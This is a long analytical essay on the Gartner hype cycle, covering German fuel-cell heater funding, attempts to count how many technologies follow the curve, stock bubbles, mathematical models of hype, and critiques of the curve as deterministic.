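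Journalists might simply have grown bored, so the study also examined what their articles forecast. Until 1998 the forecasts were rare, general and very optimistic. From 1999 to 2001 they became firm predictions of imminent success for a heating unit with an output under 10 kilowatts, the "power station in the cellar". From 2002 the papers became vague and cautious, and nobody expected a market launch before 2010. The reasons were cost and durability. In 2003 the head of the boiler maker Vaillant said that the units would become competitive at about 1,000 euros per kilowatt and that he didn't know when they would get there. Another report that year put production costs at 20,000 to 50,000 euros per kilowatt of electrical power, and the units' lifetime at about two years, against twenty for a conventional boiler.

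Research on fuel-cell heaters does not seem to have shrunk much after press attention peaked in 2001. Ruef and Markard used the number of conference days per year as a rough sign of activity. It peaked in 2002, then fell moderately and settled at a high level. Conferences are an imperfect measure because people can go on meeting after the serious work has stopped, but public funding also held up. German authorities started many new programmes and networks from 2002 onwards, and by 2005 nearly every federal state had its own funding programme for hydrogen and fuel cells. Konrad and Ruef's chart of German public funding ends with a national programme worth another 50 million euros a year.

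Company projects also continued, though some were lost. Vaillant and the Swiss firm Sulzer Hexis were the only two companies in the field until around 2000, when several European heating manufacturers joined them. Sulzer Hexis closed and dismissed its staff in October 2005, but Konrad and Ruef listed it in 2007 as Hexis, with four units of a newer model in field tests. They reported no news of two of the ten industrial projects on their list.

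Konrad and Ruef noted that this seemed to contradict other cases, in which disappointment had sharply reduced research. They gave two explanations. First, people now expected the market for fuel-cell heaters to arrive years later, but they still believed in the broader story of climate protection, secure energy and a hydrogen economy that had justified the work. Second, supporters had founded networks, associations, committees and funding schemes during the boom, and these kept going.

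Ruef and Markard also raised a simpler explanation. Public programmes take a year or more to prepare and then run for a fixed term. If that is the reason, the money would fall eventually, and a study that ended in 2004 or 2007 would have stopped too early to see it. Ruef and Markard left open how long the protected space for fuel cells could last.

American figures give this reading some support, although they concern cars. According to SCI's *Renewed faith in fuel cells*, an article in a chemical industry magazine, US Department of Energy funding for automotive fuel cells rose to 174 million dollars in 2009, then fell to 134 million in 2010 and about 100 million in 2011, a cut of more than 40 percent in two years. The peak came eight years after German newspapers had begun to lose interest in fuel cells. Leon (2011) described a similar reversal among other American backers. Early installations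 proved less reliable or less economical than predicted, investors got "cold feet", and state policymakers turned to other things. Fuel cells kept improving slowly while money and attention declined.

Timing alone cannot show that disappointment caused the American cuts, because fuel cells also competed with battery cars. According to *Tentative governing of fuel cell innovation in a dynamic network of expectations* (2019), the people who steered fuel-cell development had to adapt when expectations for battery cars rose. A government that wanted clean cars could support batteries instead and keep its promise to voters, even if it thought no worse of hydrogen than before.

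In *Technological hype and disappointment*, Bakker and Budde credited hype about hydrogen cars with ending a waiting game common with new fuels, in which car makers want to see filling stations before they build cars and fuel companies want to see cars before they build stations. The hype started a real race to innovate as well as a race in rhetoric. Disappointment then did the most damage where high expectations had not led to stable institutions and long-term commitments. This agrees with the German findings and with the hydrogen researchers' complaint that private money had become especially hard to find.

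Konrad, Markard and colleagues (2012), in *Strategic responses to fuel cell hype and disappointment*, asked why organisations in the same field reacted so differently. They found that an organisation's sensitivity to the mood around the technology depends on at least three factors: how central the technology is to its strategy, how much it depends on the approval of outsiders, and its role in the innovation system, for example as a manufacturer or a funder. A boiler maker that sees fuel cells as the successor to its main product will presumably react differently from a utility that runs one demonstration plant for publicity. They also found that the organisations' reactions together changed the pace and direction of research, the field's institutions and the set of organisations taking part. Funding that continues after a disappointment may therefore support different people and different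 work.

### When to expect a withdrawal

The mechanism yields predictions that a historian can check. Press attention should fall before funding does, and funders not bound by contracts should withdraw before those who are. A slump in attention shorter than the typical grant should therefore leave little trace in research, while a long one should affect public programmes when they come up for renewal. Investors who joined because others had should leave first, and core developers last.

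Funders are likely to withdraw abruptly when they watch one another and cannot judge the technology independently. Buyers who can test a product themselves are likely to withdraw more gradually, because each stays or leaves for its own reasons. A field is likely to survive a disappointment if its broad promise remains attractive and no other technology seems able to fulfil it. If a rival appears, as the battery car did for hydrogen, the same broad promise puts the field at risk, because supporters can move their money to the rival without giving up their goal.

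Expectations and disappointment matter less in funding small improvements to existing products, because funders can rely on figures instead of promises. When funders who did rely on promises cut a field's money, good evidence that disappointment was the cause, rather than a recession or a change of government, would be that they kept funding similar fields whose promises had not yet failed.

The mechanism also does not predict the recovery that Gartner's curve shows after the decline. Disappointed funders need a reason to return, such as better results or a new promise, and the theory does not guarantee either.

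The theory's main weakness is that it can explain almost any outcome after the fact, because a sociologist can attribute continued funding to the presence of institutions and lost funding to their absence. To test it fairly, researchers would have to record the contracts, programmes and rival technologies while expectations were still high, and use them to forecast which fields would lose their funding.

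## How many technologies follow the curve?

Few people have tried to measure how often technologies follow Gartner's curve, which requires choosing a set of technologies, tracking expectations about each one for long enough, and counting those that fit. Raskino's figure of about 40 percent for the share of innovations that reach the plateau includes both technologies that climbed steadily and ones that crashed first. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, found that academic researchers have mostly tried to confirm that hype cycles exist, using patents, press coverage or internet searches as a proxy for expectations. Such studies provide little evidence of how common the pattern is, because researchers who want to study hype naturally pick technologies that were hyped.

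### Gartner's charts as evidence

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined the 46 technologies on Gartner's energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009. They checked Gartner's placements of three of these against outside data: tidal power, solar panels, and power plants that turn coal into gas before burning it. They counted news articles to measure visibility and internet searches to measure public interest. They concluded that they had to "strongly criticize" Gartner's approach, and urged the firm to base the curve on a mathematical model so that its analysts could work with numbers.

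News counts were a fair measure for these charts, since Gartner labelled the vertical axis "visibility" until 2009. However, the seven annual charts cover, at best, the time a technology normally takes to reach the plateau by Linden and Fenn's estimates. Engineers had also been making photovoltaic cells since the 1950s, so any early burst of enthusiasm for them would fall outside the period. Three technologies are also too few to estimate what percentage follow the curve.

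In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases. They found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports, although Gartner should have passed this test easily because its analysts place every technology on the same line and don't like to move one backwards. They suggested that researchers keep the idea of hype, but not necessarily the Gartner curve, and look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within older models of how technologies grow and age. Steinert worked on both papers, so they aren't independent assessments.

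Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, made a broader count in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), which he wrote after finding no useful retrospective of Gartner's charts. He went through every emerging-technologies chart from 2000 to 2016. He found that few technologies went through an identifiable hype cycle, and that Gartner had failed to spot most of the important technologies early. *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*, a post on the blog Velcro City, quotes his conclusion that the median technology "doesn't obey the Hype Cycle".

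Some technologies hardly moved. Boing Boing's *Why tech predictors are so terrible at the job* (2017) cited Mullany's examples of technologies that "keep receding into the future". In 2000, quantum computing was supposedly more than a decade away, and Mullany thought it probably still was. Thought-controlled computers also kept reappearing, sometimes under the heading of human augmentation.

Mullany's count is strong evidence that Gartner's charts do not track technologies through the cycle they depict. It is weaker evidence about whether technologies go through that cycle, because one that Gartner drops after two years may still crash and recover without appearing on another chart. Finding out requires following the technology in other records.

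### Counting newspaper articles

*Hype cycle detection for certain waste management technologies* (Rantanen, 2016), a Finnish master's thesis, covers 16 technologies and concepts, from waste pyrolysis (breaking waste down with heat, without oxygen) to the much vaguer "sustainable business". For each, Rantanen collected articles from the United States, Germany and Brazil in the press database LexisNexis, dating from the earliest available to March 2015.

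Brazil yielded too few articles to analyse. Coverage of two technologies strongly resembled the Gartner curve in the United States, and coverage of two others did in Germany. Three more were possibly approaching a peak. That is roughly one in eight of the American and German press histories, and no technology's coverage strongly resembled the curve in both countries. Waste pyrolysis, for example, works the same way in each, so such differences must come from the press, the market or government policy.

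Some matches will also occur by chance. If a technology's press history is split into four periods, it looks like the Gartner curve when the second period has the most coverage and the fourth has more than the third. If the amount of coverage in each period were random, the second would have the most one time in four and the fourth would exceed the third one time in two, so one history in eight would have the right shape. That would be about four in a set of Rantanen's size. Real coverage does not vary purely at random, and a strong resemblance presumably requires more than these two conditions, so his four matches may well be genuine. But a count of matches means little without an estimate of how many would occur by chance.

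A Dutch study found a much higher share. Shi and Herniman report that Alkemade and Suurs (2012) analysed several thousand statements of expectation about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, and found signs of hype-cycle dynamics in all three technologies they followed. Biofuels were a fashionable option for cleaner cars in those years, whereas landfill gas has never excited many people. The result can therefore range from one in eight to three out of three, depending on the field and the measure.

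### A fifth of breakthrough technologies

The Economist traced breakthrough technologies over time in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (August 2024) and found that "perhaps a fifth" went from innovation to excitement to despondency to widespread adoption. Plenty of others came into wide use without a crash. It estimated that six in ten of the technologies that fall into the trough never recover.

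If 20 of every 100 technologies complete the cycle, and these 20 are the four in ten that climb out of the trough, then 20 / 0.4 = 50 technologies must have fallen in, and 30 of those never climbed out. The other 50 never fell in, either because people adopted them without much fuss or because nobody expected much of them. This assumes that both of The Economist's figures describe the same set of technologies, and that every technology that climbs out of the trough reaches wide use.

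The result is sensitive to the two shares, which are round numbers. If s technologies complete the journey and a fraction d of those that enter the trough stay there, then s / (1 − d) entered it. If 15 complete the journey and half of those in the trough stay there, 30 entered it. If 25 complete the journey and seven in ten stay in the trough, about 83 entered it. The Economist's figures therefore show that the full journey is the exception, but not how common the trough is.

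On these figures, a client who buys in the trough and can't tell which technologies will last has roughly a four in ten chance of picking one that does. Her purchases pay off on average only if each success earns more than one and a half times what each failure costs, since 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. That may be a reasonable gamble for a cheap trial, but perhaps not for replacing a company's main computer system.

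### Which technologies to count

The share of technologies that follow the curve also depends on which ones the researcher starts with. As an illustration, if Raskino's 40 percent applied to the same 100 technologies, 40 would have come into wide use, 20 after a crash and 20 without one.

| Technologies counted | Number | Completed the whole journey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 20 | 20 percent |
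| Those that fell into the trough | 50 | 20 | 40 percent |
| Those that came into wide use | 40 | 20 | 50 percent |

Someone who judges by the technologies in her own home and office is using the bottom row. Half of those technologies followed the curve, and she never comes across the 30 that crashed for good. This is survivorship bias, drawing conclusions from the cases that lasted because the others are out of sight. Mullany blamed the curve's popularity on this and on hindsight bias, which leads people to remember their predictions as better than they were. He compared the Gartner curve to the hero's journey of myth. The Velcro City post describes the same plot in academic theories of innovation, in which a hopeful young technology struggles against the established ones and wins.

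Gartner's charts cover technologies that interested its clients and analysts, so they probably include too many fashionable technologies and too few ones that drew little attention. Gerard points out that smartphones first appeared on the charts in 2006, already on the slope of enlightenment. A researcher working from the charts might count smartphones as having skipped the hype, although the charts show only that Gartner had not listed them before.

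Name changes also cause errors. If a technology peaks under one name and recovers under another, a researcher who searches by name will record one failure and one steady success instead of one full cycle. Mullany's and Rantanen's counts may both be too low for this reason. Grouping related names could avoid the problem, but the researcher then has to decide whether the technology that recovered is the same one that crashed.

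Counting too early also inflates the share of technologies that never rise again, because it includes some that have not risen yet. A count made in 2000 would have put the battery car among the permanent failures. The Economist's estimate of six in ten is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, at least for recent technologies.

### Bubbles in the stock market

Newspaper coverage measures attention, which can differ a great deal from what people are willing to pay. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch (2019) used the record of investment in technology companies' shares to study why some innovations attract a speculative bubble and others don't. They criticized earlier studies for looking only at bubbles, and compared this with studying the diets of only the horses that won the Triple Crown, a set of American races. Even if the winners ate a lot of oats, researchers couldn't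 tell whether oats helped without knowing what the losers ate.

They started with 58 major innovations between 1850 and 1970, taken from the literature on long economic waves. (The publisher's description of the book counts 88 technologies over 150 years, presumably because later chapters add more recent ones.) For each innovation, they read its history and the newspapers of the time to see how people expected to make money from it. Many of the early industries did not appear in any database of share prices, so the researchers sometimes built their own price index from old newspapers.

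Goldfarb and Kirsch call any large rise and fall in prices a boom and bust episode. They reserve the word "bubble" for episodes in which inexperienced investors poured in and a persuasive story about the technology was going round. They found that four conditions make a bubble more likely:

- Nobody knows how companies will make money from the technology, or which companies will.
- Investors can buy shares in firms whose fortunes depend on that one technology, which they call "pure-play" firms.
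- A simple story brings investors' beliefs into line, as Charles Lindbergh's solo flight across the Atlantic may have done for aviation.
- Many novices are investing.

Online retail met all four in the late 1990s. In February 2000 investors valued the toy shop eToys at 7.7 billion dollars, although its 1999 sales were about what Toys "R" Us sold in a single day. The story was that companies had to "get big fast" and profits would follow. Venture capitalists with less than five years in the business made 10 percent of all venture investments in the early 1990s and 40 percent by 2000. eToys closed in March 2001.

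Two of the four conditions, the story and the novices, are also part of the definition of a bubble, so we should expect bubbles to tend to have them. The claim would be more informative if it were about booms and busts in general, which can occur without either. The other two conditions, uncertainty and pure-play firms, are not part of the definition.

Goldfarb and Kirsch say that the conditions for a bubble have historically been rare because few people could buy the relevant assets. Alexander Graham Bell demonstrated his telephone in 1876, and in 1879 his company struggled to sell $100 shares at $50. Then Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, agreed to stay out of the telephone business, and within months the last of the shares sold for $600. But twelve people owned more than half of the company, and even the average small holding had cost about three times a worker's annual earnings,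 so ordinary people's excitement about telephones could not affect the price. A count of bubbles will therefore miss surges of hope about technologies that the public could not invest in.

After 1881, when it became easier to buy shares, Bell's share price followed a pattern similar to Gartner's curve. It rose from 145 dollars in October 1881 to 296 in March 1883, fell to 150 by the summer of 1884, and later settled between 200 and 230. Goldfarb and Kirsch suggest that lawsuits over Bell's patents may have caused the fall, and the price recovered after the Supreme Court ruled in the company's favour. If so, the price followed the curve without investors becoming disillusioned with the telephone itself.

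The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) shows how far share prices can diverge from a technology's use. Its shares rose from 43 dollars in January 1926 to 568 in September 1929, then fell to 15 in 1932. Radio as a technology hardly had a trough, since Americans went on buying radios through the Depression. Allowing for dividends, the shares did not regain their 1929 level until the 1960s, by which time RCA made most of its money from television.

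Figures for a whole market can also hide a crash in one industry. *Bubble Investing*, a study of national stock markets since 1900, found that markets that had doubled in value lost those gains only about 10 percent of the time. After a boom, a crash was only slightly more likely than usual. Those odds are far better than The Economist's for technologies in the trough, but they describe whole markets, in which stable industries offset the ones that collapse. An index of 400 dotcom companies lost 80 percent of its value in the nine months after March 2000, much more than the broad American indices lost in the whole downturn.

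Goldfarb and Kirsch's list contains only innovations that turned out to matter. Some produced bubbles and some did not, so importance alone does not cause a boom and bust. The list can't show how many technologies recover, because it leaves out any that boomed, crashed and vanished.

### Was the chart only a warning?

Gartner's defenders can reply that the firm never promised that every technology would reach the end of the curve. Gartner now says that "some fall off along the way", and according to Gerard its 2018 guide had a label for technologies that would become "obsolete before plateau". Fenn meant the chart as a warning to buyers, and a warning can be useful even if it usually turns out to be unnecessary. Lee Rainie of the Pew Research Center accepted that the chart was "not specifically based on data" but added that the analysts' judgements often matched those of other elite observers,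 and that few people had challenged the general trends. That agreement is weak support, because the other observers also see mainly the technologies that survived.

The warning holds up well because it depends only on publicity often running ahead of usefulness, not on whether the technologies later recover. Fosdick's databases and the German fuel-cell heaters are good examples, and by The Economist's figures about half of breakthrough technologies disappoint people badly at some point.

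The defence does not extend to the right-hand side of the chart, because the years-to-plateau estimate beside each dot is a forecast that anyone can check against what happened. Cautious companies are usually advised to wait until a technology has come through the trough. In the illustration above, half of the successful technologies never had a trough, so a company that followed this advice would have missed them or bought them late.

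A manager whose company's new system is in the trough sees only recovery ahead on the curve, although The Economist estimates that more technologies drop out than recover. Gartner could find out what became of every technology it has placed in the trough and print the recovery rate next to the curve.

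## Can the curve appear without any change in the technology?

Several researchers have built models in which interest in a technology rises and collapses, and sometimes recovers, although the technology itself stays the same. A formula for the curve also shows why a technology's history is little help in predicting whether it will recover from the trough.

### The curve as a formula

Gartner describes its curve in words, as a burst of enthusiasm combined with an S-curve. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, complain that the relationship between the two "remains only sketchily articulated in the literature". The simplest way to make it exact is to add a bell curve to a logistic function:

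E(t) = A·exp(−(t − m)² / 2s²) + L / (1 + exp(−k(t − c)))

E(t) stands for expectations t years after the trigger, and exp(x) means e to the power x. In the first term, A is the height of the burst of enthusiasm, m is the year it peaks, and s sets how long it lasts. The second term is a logistic function that levels off at L, with its midpoint in year c and steepness k.

Three hypothetical technologies share the same burst, with A = 1, m = 2 and s = 1. The first becomes widely useful, with L = 0.6, k = 1 and c = 7. The second finds only a small niche, with L = 0.06, k = 1 and c = 4.7. The third is a fad, with L = 0.

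| Year | Useful technology | Niche technology | Fad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Until year 4 the three columns never differ by more than 0.03, or 3 percent of the peak. Nobody can measure expectations that precisely by counting newspaper articles. The difference becomes clear only around year 6, after the trough.

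The S-curve contributes very little in the early years. Long before its midpoint it is roughly L·exp(k(t − c)), which in year 2 is 0.6·exp(−5), or about 0.004. L and c are also hard to tell apart at that stage. A plateau one tenth as high, with a midpoint 2.3 years earlier, produces nearly the same first four years, so the niche technology in the table can look like the useful one. Gerard objects that it is silly to invoke the hype curve in the trough, because nobody has evidence then that the technology will recover, and in this example he is right, at least for someone who can see only the total.

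### When the two parts have separate records

Campani and Vaglio (2014), in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, built a similar sum out of research activity. They assumed that the total number of scientific papers on a new subject follows a logistic curve, so the number published each year rises and falls in a bell curve. They also assumed that engineers draw on all the accumulated scientific knowledge, so the number of patents per year follows the running total of papers after a delay, then levels off. If the delay is long enough, annual papers and patents added together trace a peak, a dip and a plateau.

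The dip in this model is a gap between the years when scientists publish most and the years when engineers patent most, and the model involves no disappointment. Papers and patents have no common unit, so Campani and Vaglio had to choose how much weight to give a patent relative to a paper. They set the patent plateau at half the height of the paper peak.

They tested the model on organic light-emitting diodes (OLEDs), the light sources in many phone screens, using more than 8,000 papers and roughly 20,000 patents. Papers took off around 1990 and patents around 1995. Papers peaked and patents began to level off, as the model required, but the delay between the two was too short to produce the dip. Other fields, including carbon-60 molecules and giant magnetoresistance, showed a similar delay of four to six years.

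The formula behaves the same way. If the useful technology's midpoint comes in year 3 instead of year 7, expectations never fall below 0.53 on their way to a plateau of 0.6, and few people would call that a trough.

### Stale information

The bell curve describes a burst of enthusiasm without explaining it. Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler propose a mechanism in *Opinion formation dynamics*. In their model, reports about a new technology enter a public pool at a steady rate, and all of them are enthusiastic at first. Experts repeatedly take out the report that has waited longest. If it is still enthusiastic, they put a fresh version back. If it has waited longer than a critical time, it has turned sceptical because flaws have come to light, and the experts discard it. The number of reports in the pool represents expectations.

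Suppose that 10 new reports arrive each month, the experts can read 40 a month, and a report turns sceptical after twelve months unread. At first the pool is small, so the experts get to every report quickly and none turns sceptical. The pool grows by 10 reports a month and holds 480 after four years. A report that arrives then waits 480 / 40 = 12 months, long enough to turn sceptical. By the time the experts read it, the pool has grown to 600.

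From month 60 every report they pick up is sceptical. They discard 40 a month while only 10 arrive, so the pool shrinks to 120 in sixteen months. Expectations rise for five years and then fall by four fifths, although nothing special happens to the technology in month 60. The collapse is sudden because the experts learn about the flaws late.

The model covers a single cycle and leaves out the maturing of the technology, so it has no plateau. If the process continues at the same rates, the pool refills to 600 and collapses again. That looks more like one of Gartner's "phoenix" technologies than like the curve on its charts.

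They did not fit the model to data, but argued that three numbers (how fast reports arrive, how fast experts read, and how long a report stays enthusiastic) would be enough to match the rise, fall and length of a real hype. According to their review of earlier work, in 2017 Silvestrini and colleagues did estimate their rates from data. That method can be fitted to any existing hype pattern, but it does not explain where hype comes from. The review also mentions a stock-market model in which traders amplify a random run of good news into a bubble, so even the trigger may be luck.

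*Opinion formation dynamics* also offers investors an alarm for detecting when expectations turn. Reducing false alarms delays the warning, but the extra delay is modest. Once false alarms are rare, making them ten times rarer adds only a fixed amount to the average delay, although that amount is larger when the data are noisy. The alarm indicates that the peak has probably passed, but not whether a recovery will follow.

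### Can a recovery be social too?

*Mirage of maturity* (Akiyama, Long and Yoshida, 2026) goes further. The economics index RePEc lists its subtitle as "How social dynamics alone can generate the Hype Cycle of technological expectations". If that is right, expectations can recover from the trough even if the technology has not improved.

A model from epidemiology shows how the curve could appear without any change in the technology. In a SIRS model, susceptible people catch an infection, recover with some immunity, and become susceptible again when the immunity wears off. *The rise and fall of ideas' popularity*, by Mazzarisi, Muscillo and colleagues, applies this kind of model to ideas.

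As a made-up example, suppose everyone is either curious about a technology, enthusiastic about it, or bored with it. Each quarter, the share of people who become enthusiastic is 1.5 times the product of the enthusiastic and curious shares. Half of the existing enthusiasts get bored, and a tenth of the bored become curious again. At the start, 1 percent of people are enthusiastic and the rest are curious.

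The share of enthusiasts peaks at 39 percent after seven quarters, when too few curious people remain to replace those who get bored. It falls to 6 percent by the fifteenth quarter. By then many bored people have become curious again, so enthusiasm spreads a second time, to about 14 percent, before settling at 11 percent. The result has a peak, a trough, a slope and a plateau, although nothing in the example represents how well the technology works.

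If bored people never become curious again, enthusiasm peaks in the same quarter, at 37 percent, and then dies out for good. As with the formula, someone watching the rise could not tell whether bored people would become curious again.

Neither the example nor the article's subtitle shows that any real recovery happened this way. I invented the example's figures for boredom and curiosity, and the subtitle is only a claim about what can happen.

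### Buyers who have what they want

Interest can also fall because buyers are satisfied. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, compare demand for a product to hunger, which disappears after a meal and then returns. In their basic model, investment increases supply, supply uses up demand, and sales attract more investment.

The outcome depends on how strongly investors respond to sales. With the chosen parameter values, a response rate below 0.001 is too weak for the product to take off. Between 0.001 and 0.005 the market settles down. Above 0.005 supply keeps overshooting demand, and the market swings between boom and bust indefinitely, without any outside shock.

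Roman and Bertolotti then linked several related technologies in a network, so that demand for one enlarges the potential market for its neighbours. When investment and this spillover are both low, demand overshoots, falls back and settles, and they cite Fenn's 1995 note at this point. When they made the spillover five times stronger, the booms became irregular and demand eventually collapsed to zero. Two runs whose starting demand differed by only 0.01 soon diverged, so nobody could predict the timing of a bust far ahead, even with the right model.

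The model's values were chosen to illustrate possible behaviours, not to match a real market. Its closest comparison with boom-and-bust data uses 6.1 million sales of non-fungible tokens (NFTs), tradable certificates of ownership for digital items, between 2017 and 2021. The simulated and real booms look alike, but Roman and Bertolotti did not estimate the model's rates from the sales. Speculation would explain the NFT boom at least as well as satisfied demand, since many buyers presumably wanted to resell.

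### When the technology does improve

Other models include technological progress. *Modeling Hype*, a paper for the 2026 System Dynamics conference, simulates feedback between quantities that build up over time. In the simulation, people adjust their expectations to the performance they perceive, and the media amplify those expectations. Adoption funds further development, which improves the technology quickly at first and more slowly as it nears its limits.

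In preliminary runs of the model, expectations overshot, adoption slowed temporarily after the technology disappointed people, and then adoption recovered as the technology improved. The depth and timing of the slump depended strongly on how readily the media respond, how slowly people revise their expectations, and how fast developers learn. The model has not yet been calibrated with industry data.

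Shi and Herniman link the hype curve to the S-curve without equations. They divide expectations into emotional ones, which are vague about what will happen and when, and logical ones, which make specific claims about the near future. Emotional expectations spread and fade quickly, while logical ones take longer to work out, spread and fade. Added together, the two can produce a peak, a dip and a second rise.

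This solves a problem with Gartner's version, since both parts are now expectations and can sensibly be added. It also explains where adoption begins. Most of the hype curve happens before anyone has bought the technology, so the first buyers have no satisfied customers to copy and go by their own expectations, which by then are less emotional and more logical. If they succeed, later buyers can follow their example, and the S-curve of adoption starts. In this account the recovery does depend on the technology, because logical expectations become easier to form as performance improves.

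It is less obvious why hopeful emotions should win over fearful ones at the start. Shi and Herniman rely on prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, which predicts that people take more risks when a gain is unlikely. They think this describes people who back an untried idea, but it may fit the public less well, since people can fear a new technology without having a stake in it.

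Shi and Herniman's own evidence comes from interviews with experts on impact investing, which puts money into solving problems such as poverty and environmental damage. They coded the events the experts recalled from 2005 to 2018 as emotional or logical in appeal. Positive emotional expectations peaked around 2009, while logical ones rose steadily. Shi and Herniman call this a preliminary attempt. The experts also knew how things had turned out, which may have made the early enthusiasm look more emotional than it seemed at the time.

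### One shape, several causes

These models give at least five reasons why interest might fall after a peak: flaws come to light late, people get bored, buyers already have what they want, expectations outrun a technology that is still improving, or scientists finish before engineers get going. Outside events can also cause a fall, as patent lawsuits may have done with Bell's share price in the 1880s. A count of newspaper articles that rises, falls and rises again is compatible with nearly all of these explanations.

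A model that produces the curve shows that its mechanism would be enough to cause it if the assumptions held, but not that the mechanism was at work in a particular case. A good fit is limited evidence that it was, because the formula for E(t) has six adjustable numbers and can match many histories, including some in which the second rise had nothing to do with performance.

Data on sales, trial results and performance can distinguish the explanations. If interest fell because buyers were satisfied, sales should have been high beforehand. If it fell because people were bored, it should have faded even where trials went well. If expectations recovered because the technology matured, its performance should have improved first. Ruef and Markard had some of this evidence for fuel-cell heaters. The high costs and short lifetimes described in press reports fit disappointment better than boredom.

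Forecasting a curve is a harder test of a model than fitting a finished one. Campani and Vaglio predicted in 2014 that by 2020 the number of OLED papers per year would fall to less than half its maximum while patents held steady. None of the other models came with a dated forecast of this kind.

Rising expectations are weak evidence that a product has improved, because they may only mean that enough people have forgotten why they lost interest. A company that waits for the slope before it starts trials would learn more from the product's failure rate or cost per unit, which it can track while the technology is still in the trough.

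## Is the hype-disappointment model deterministic?

Critics often call the Gartner curve deterministic, but they use the word for four different claims:

- The stages come in a fixed order.
- Recovery from the trough is assured.
- The technology alone drives the sequence, and society adapts to it.
- People's choices cannot change what happens.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. The general hype-disappointment cycle, for example, has stages in a fixed order but doesn't include a recovery. Someone who blames every crash on panicking investors rather than on the technology may still think nobody can prevent a panic.

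### Who makes these claims?

Scott Brinker, who writes about marketing technology, plainly claimed a fixed order in chiefmartec's *The one thing everybody forgets about Gartner's hype cycle, even in martech*, where he described five stages that "almost all new technologies follow". Linden and Fenn came close to the same claim in their 2003 report for Gartner, where they wrote that most technologies "will inevitably progress" through overenthusiasm and disillusionment. "Most" is hard to reconcile with "inevitably", because an inevitable pattern has no exceptions. They also applied "inevitably" only to the rise and the fall, not to the recovery.

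Elsewhere, Fenn has come closer to promising a recovery. In an article excerpted in Hot Air's *The never ending technology hype cycle* (2014), she said a technology usually doesn't die if it truly holds promise, because engineers keep working on it in a garage or a well-funded laboratory. This claim is hard to check because people tend to recognise true promise only after a technology has succeeded.

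People with a stake in a struggling technology often drop Fenn's qualifiers, "usually" and "if". Bitcoin's promoters did so during the slumps that Gerard described. The Economist's *Free exchange* column found the same habit in Silicon Valley in 2024, when technologists responded to doubts about AI with pity and asked whether the doubter had heard of the hype cycle.

Prospect's *Escaping the tech hype cycle* (2026) blames hype on "technodeterminism", the idea that a sufficiently developed technology will spread through society because of the efficiencies it creates. Prospect grants the idea some merit, since railways, flight and container shipping did displace older ways of doing things. But it objects that the idea makes one particular future look inevitable, usually the one technologists and investors want.

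Gartner explains the curve in nearly the opposite way. Linden and Fenn wrote that "the invariant in the equation is people, not the technology". Fenn later said in *The Anatomy of Hype*, a collection of interviews by the design agency Your Majesty, that the hype cycle is about "human reaction to novelty". According to CIO Wiki, a common criticism of the curve is that the outcome doesn't depend on the nature of the technology, so critics have criticized the curve for giving technology both too much influence and too little.

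The two accusations of determinism apply to different halves of Gartner's chart. The left half shows the crowd behaving in much the same way whatever the invention, while the line on the right climbs as time passes, as if the technology matured by itself. The chart leaves out whoever pays the engineers during the trough, but according to Gartner's text, investment continues only if the surviving suppliers improve their products enough to satisfy early adopters.

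The claim that choices cannot change the cycle is harder to attribute to anyone. Fenn told Pollock and Williams that the chart was "a mirror held up to reality", and that it showed something that "occurs naturally in the wild". She cited tulips and railways as earlier booms and busts. Belsunces Gonçalves and Bareis reject this view in *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy* (2025), calling hype "a deliberate project" that steers people's imagination towards futures that often benefit elites.

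### The critics' case

Virtual reality shows how people can use the curve to excuse a technology's failure for decades. According to Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022), Gartner's 1995 chart showed virtual reality heading into the trough. By 2003 Linden and Fenn listed it among technologies that had shrunk to niche uses. In 2021 Mark Zuckerberg renamed Facebook's parent company Meta, after the virtual world he expected people to enter through headsets. Prospect reports that Meta sold only 20 million headsets worldwide between 2021 and 2023, and that early in 2026 it closed three game studios and laid off 1,000 people who worked on virtual reality.

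Thirty-one years after that first chart, a promoter can still say that virtual reality is in the trough and will come out of it. This may be true, since the battery car also needed decades, but a supporter could draw the same encouragement from the curve if virtual reality were never going to succeed. According to Prospect, tech companies like to read their failures as products that haven't reached the plateau yet.

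The reasoning behind the excuse is also faulty, because it is based only on technologies that survived a trough. In the illustration built on Raskino's and The Economist's figures, technologies that fell into the trough were as likely to come into wide use as technologies in general. If those rough figures were right, an investor would learn nothing about a technology's prospects from its fall into the trough.

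The curve is also hard to prove wrong. deepfreeze9's *Gartner's Hype Cycle as myth* (2021) points out that the time axis has no units, so equal distances along it may represent very different lengths of time. The curve also assumes that entrepreneurs, governments and buyers all have the same expectations at the same moment. Because the timescale is not fixed, a technology that is late to recover can be treated as being at an earlier point on the curve than people thought. Mesh networking first appeared on Gartner's emerging-technologies chart in 2003 and was on nine of the next eleven charts. According to CIO Wiki, it never got past the trough before it disappeared. Its position did not contradict the model in any of those years.

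The most serious criticism of the curve is that it hides uncertainties about funding, regulation and customers. deepfreeze9 describes it as a simple story in which the technology is the hero and everyone else is background. Yet many turning points in the history of real technologies were decisions. California required car makers to sell zero-emission vehicles, and Western Union agreed to stay out of the telephone business. John Doerr's venture capital firm put 38 million dollars into the Segway scooter, at the time its largest investment in any company. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in display and camera, worked well enough, but according to Prospect people hated the idea that its wearers might be recording them. They rejected it because they objected to surveillance, and labelling this "disillusionment" implies that they had merely expected too much.

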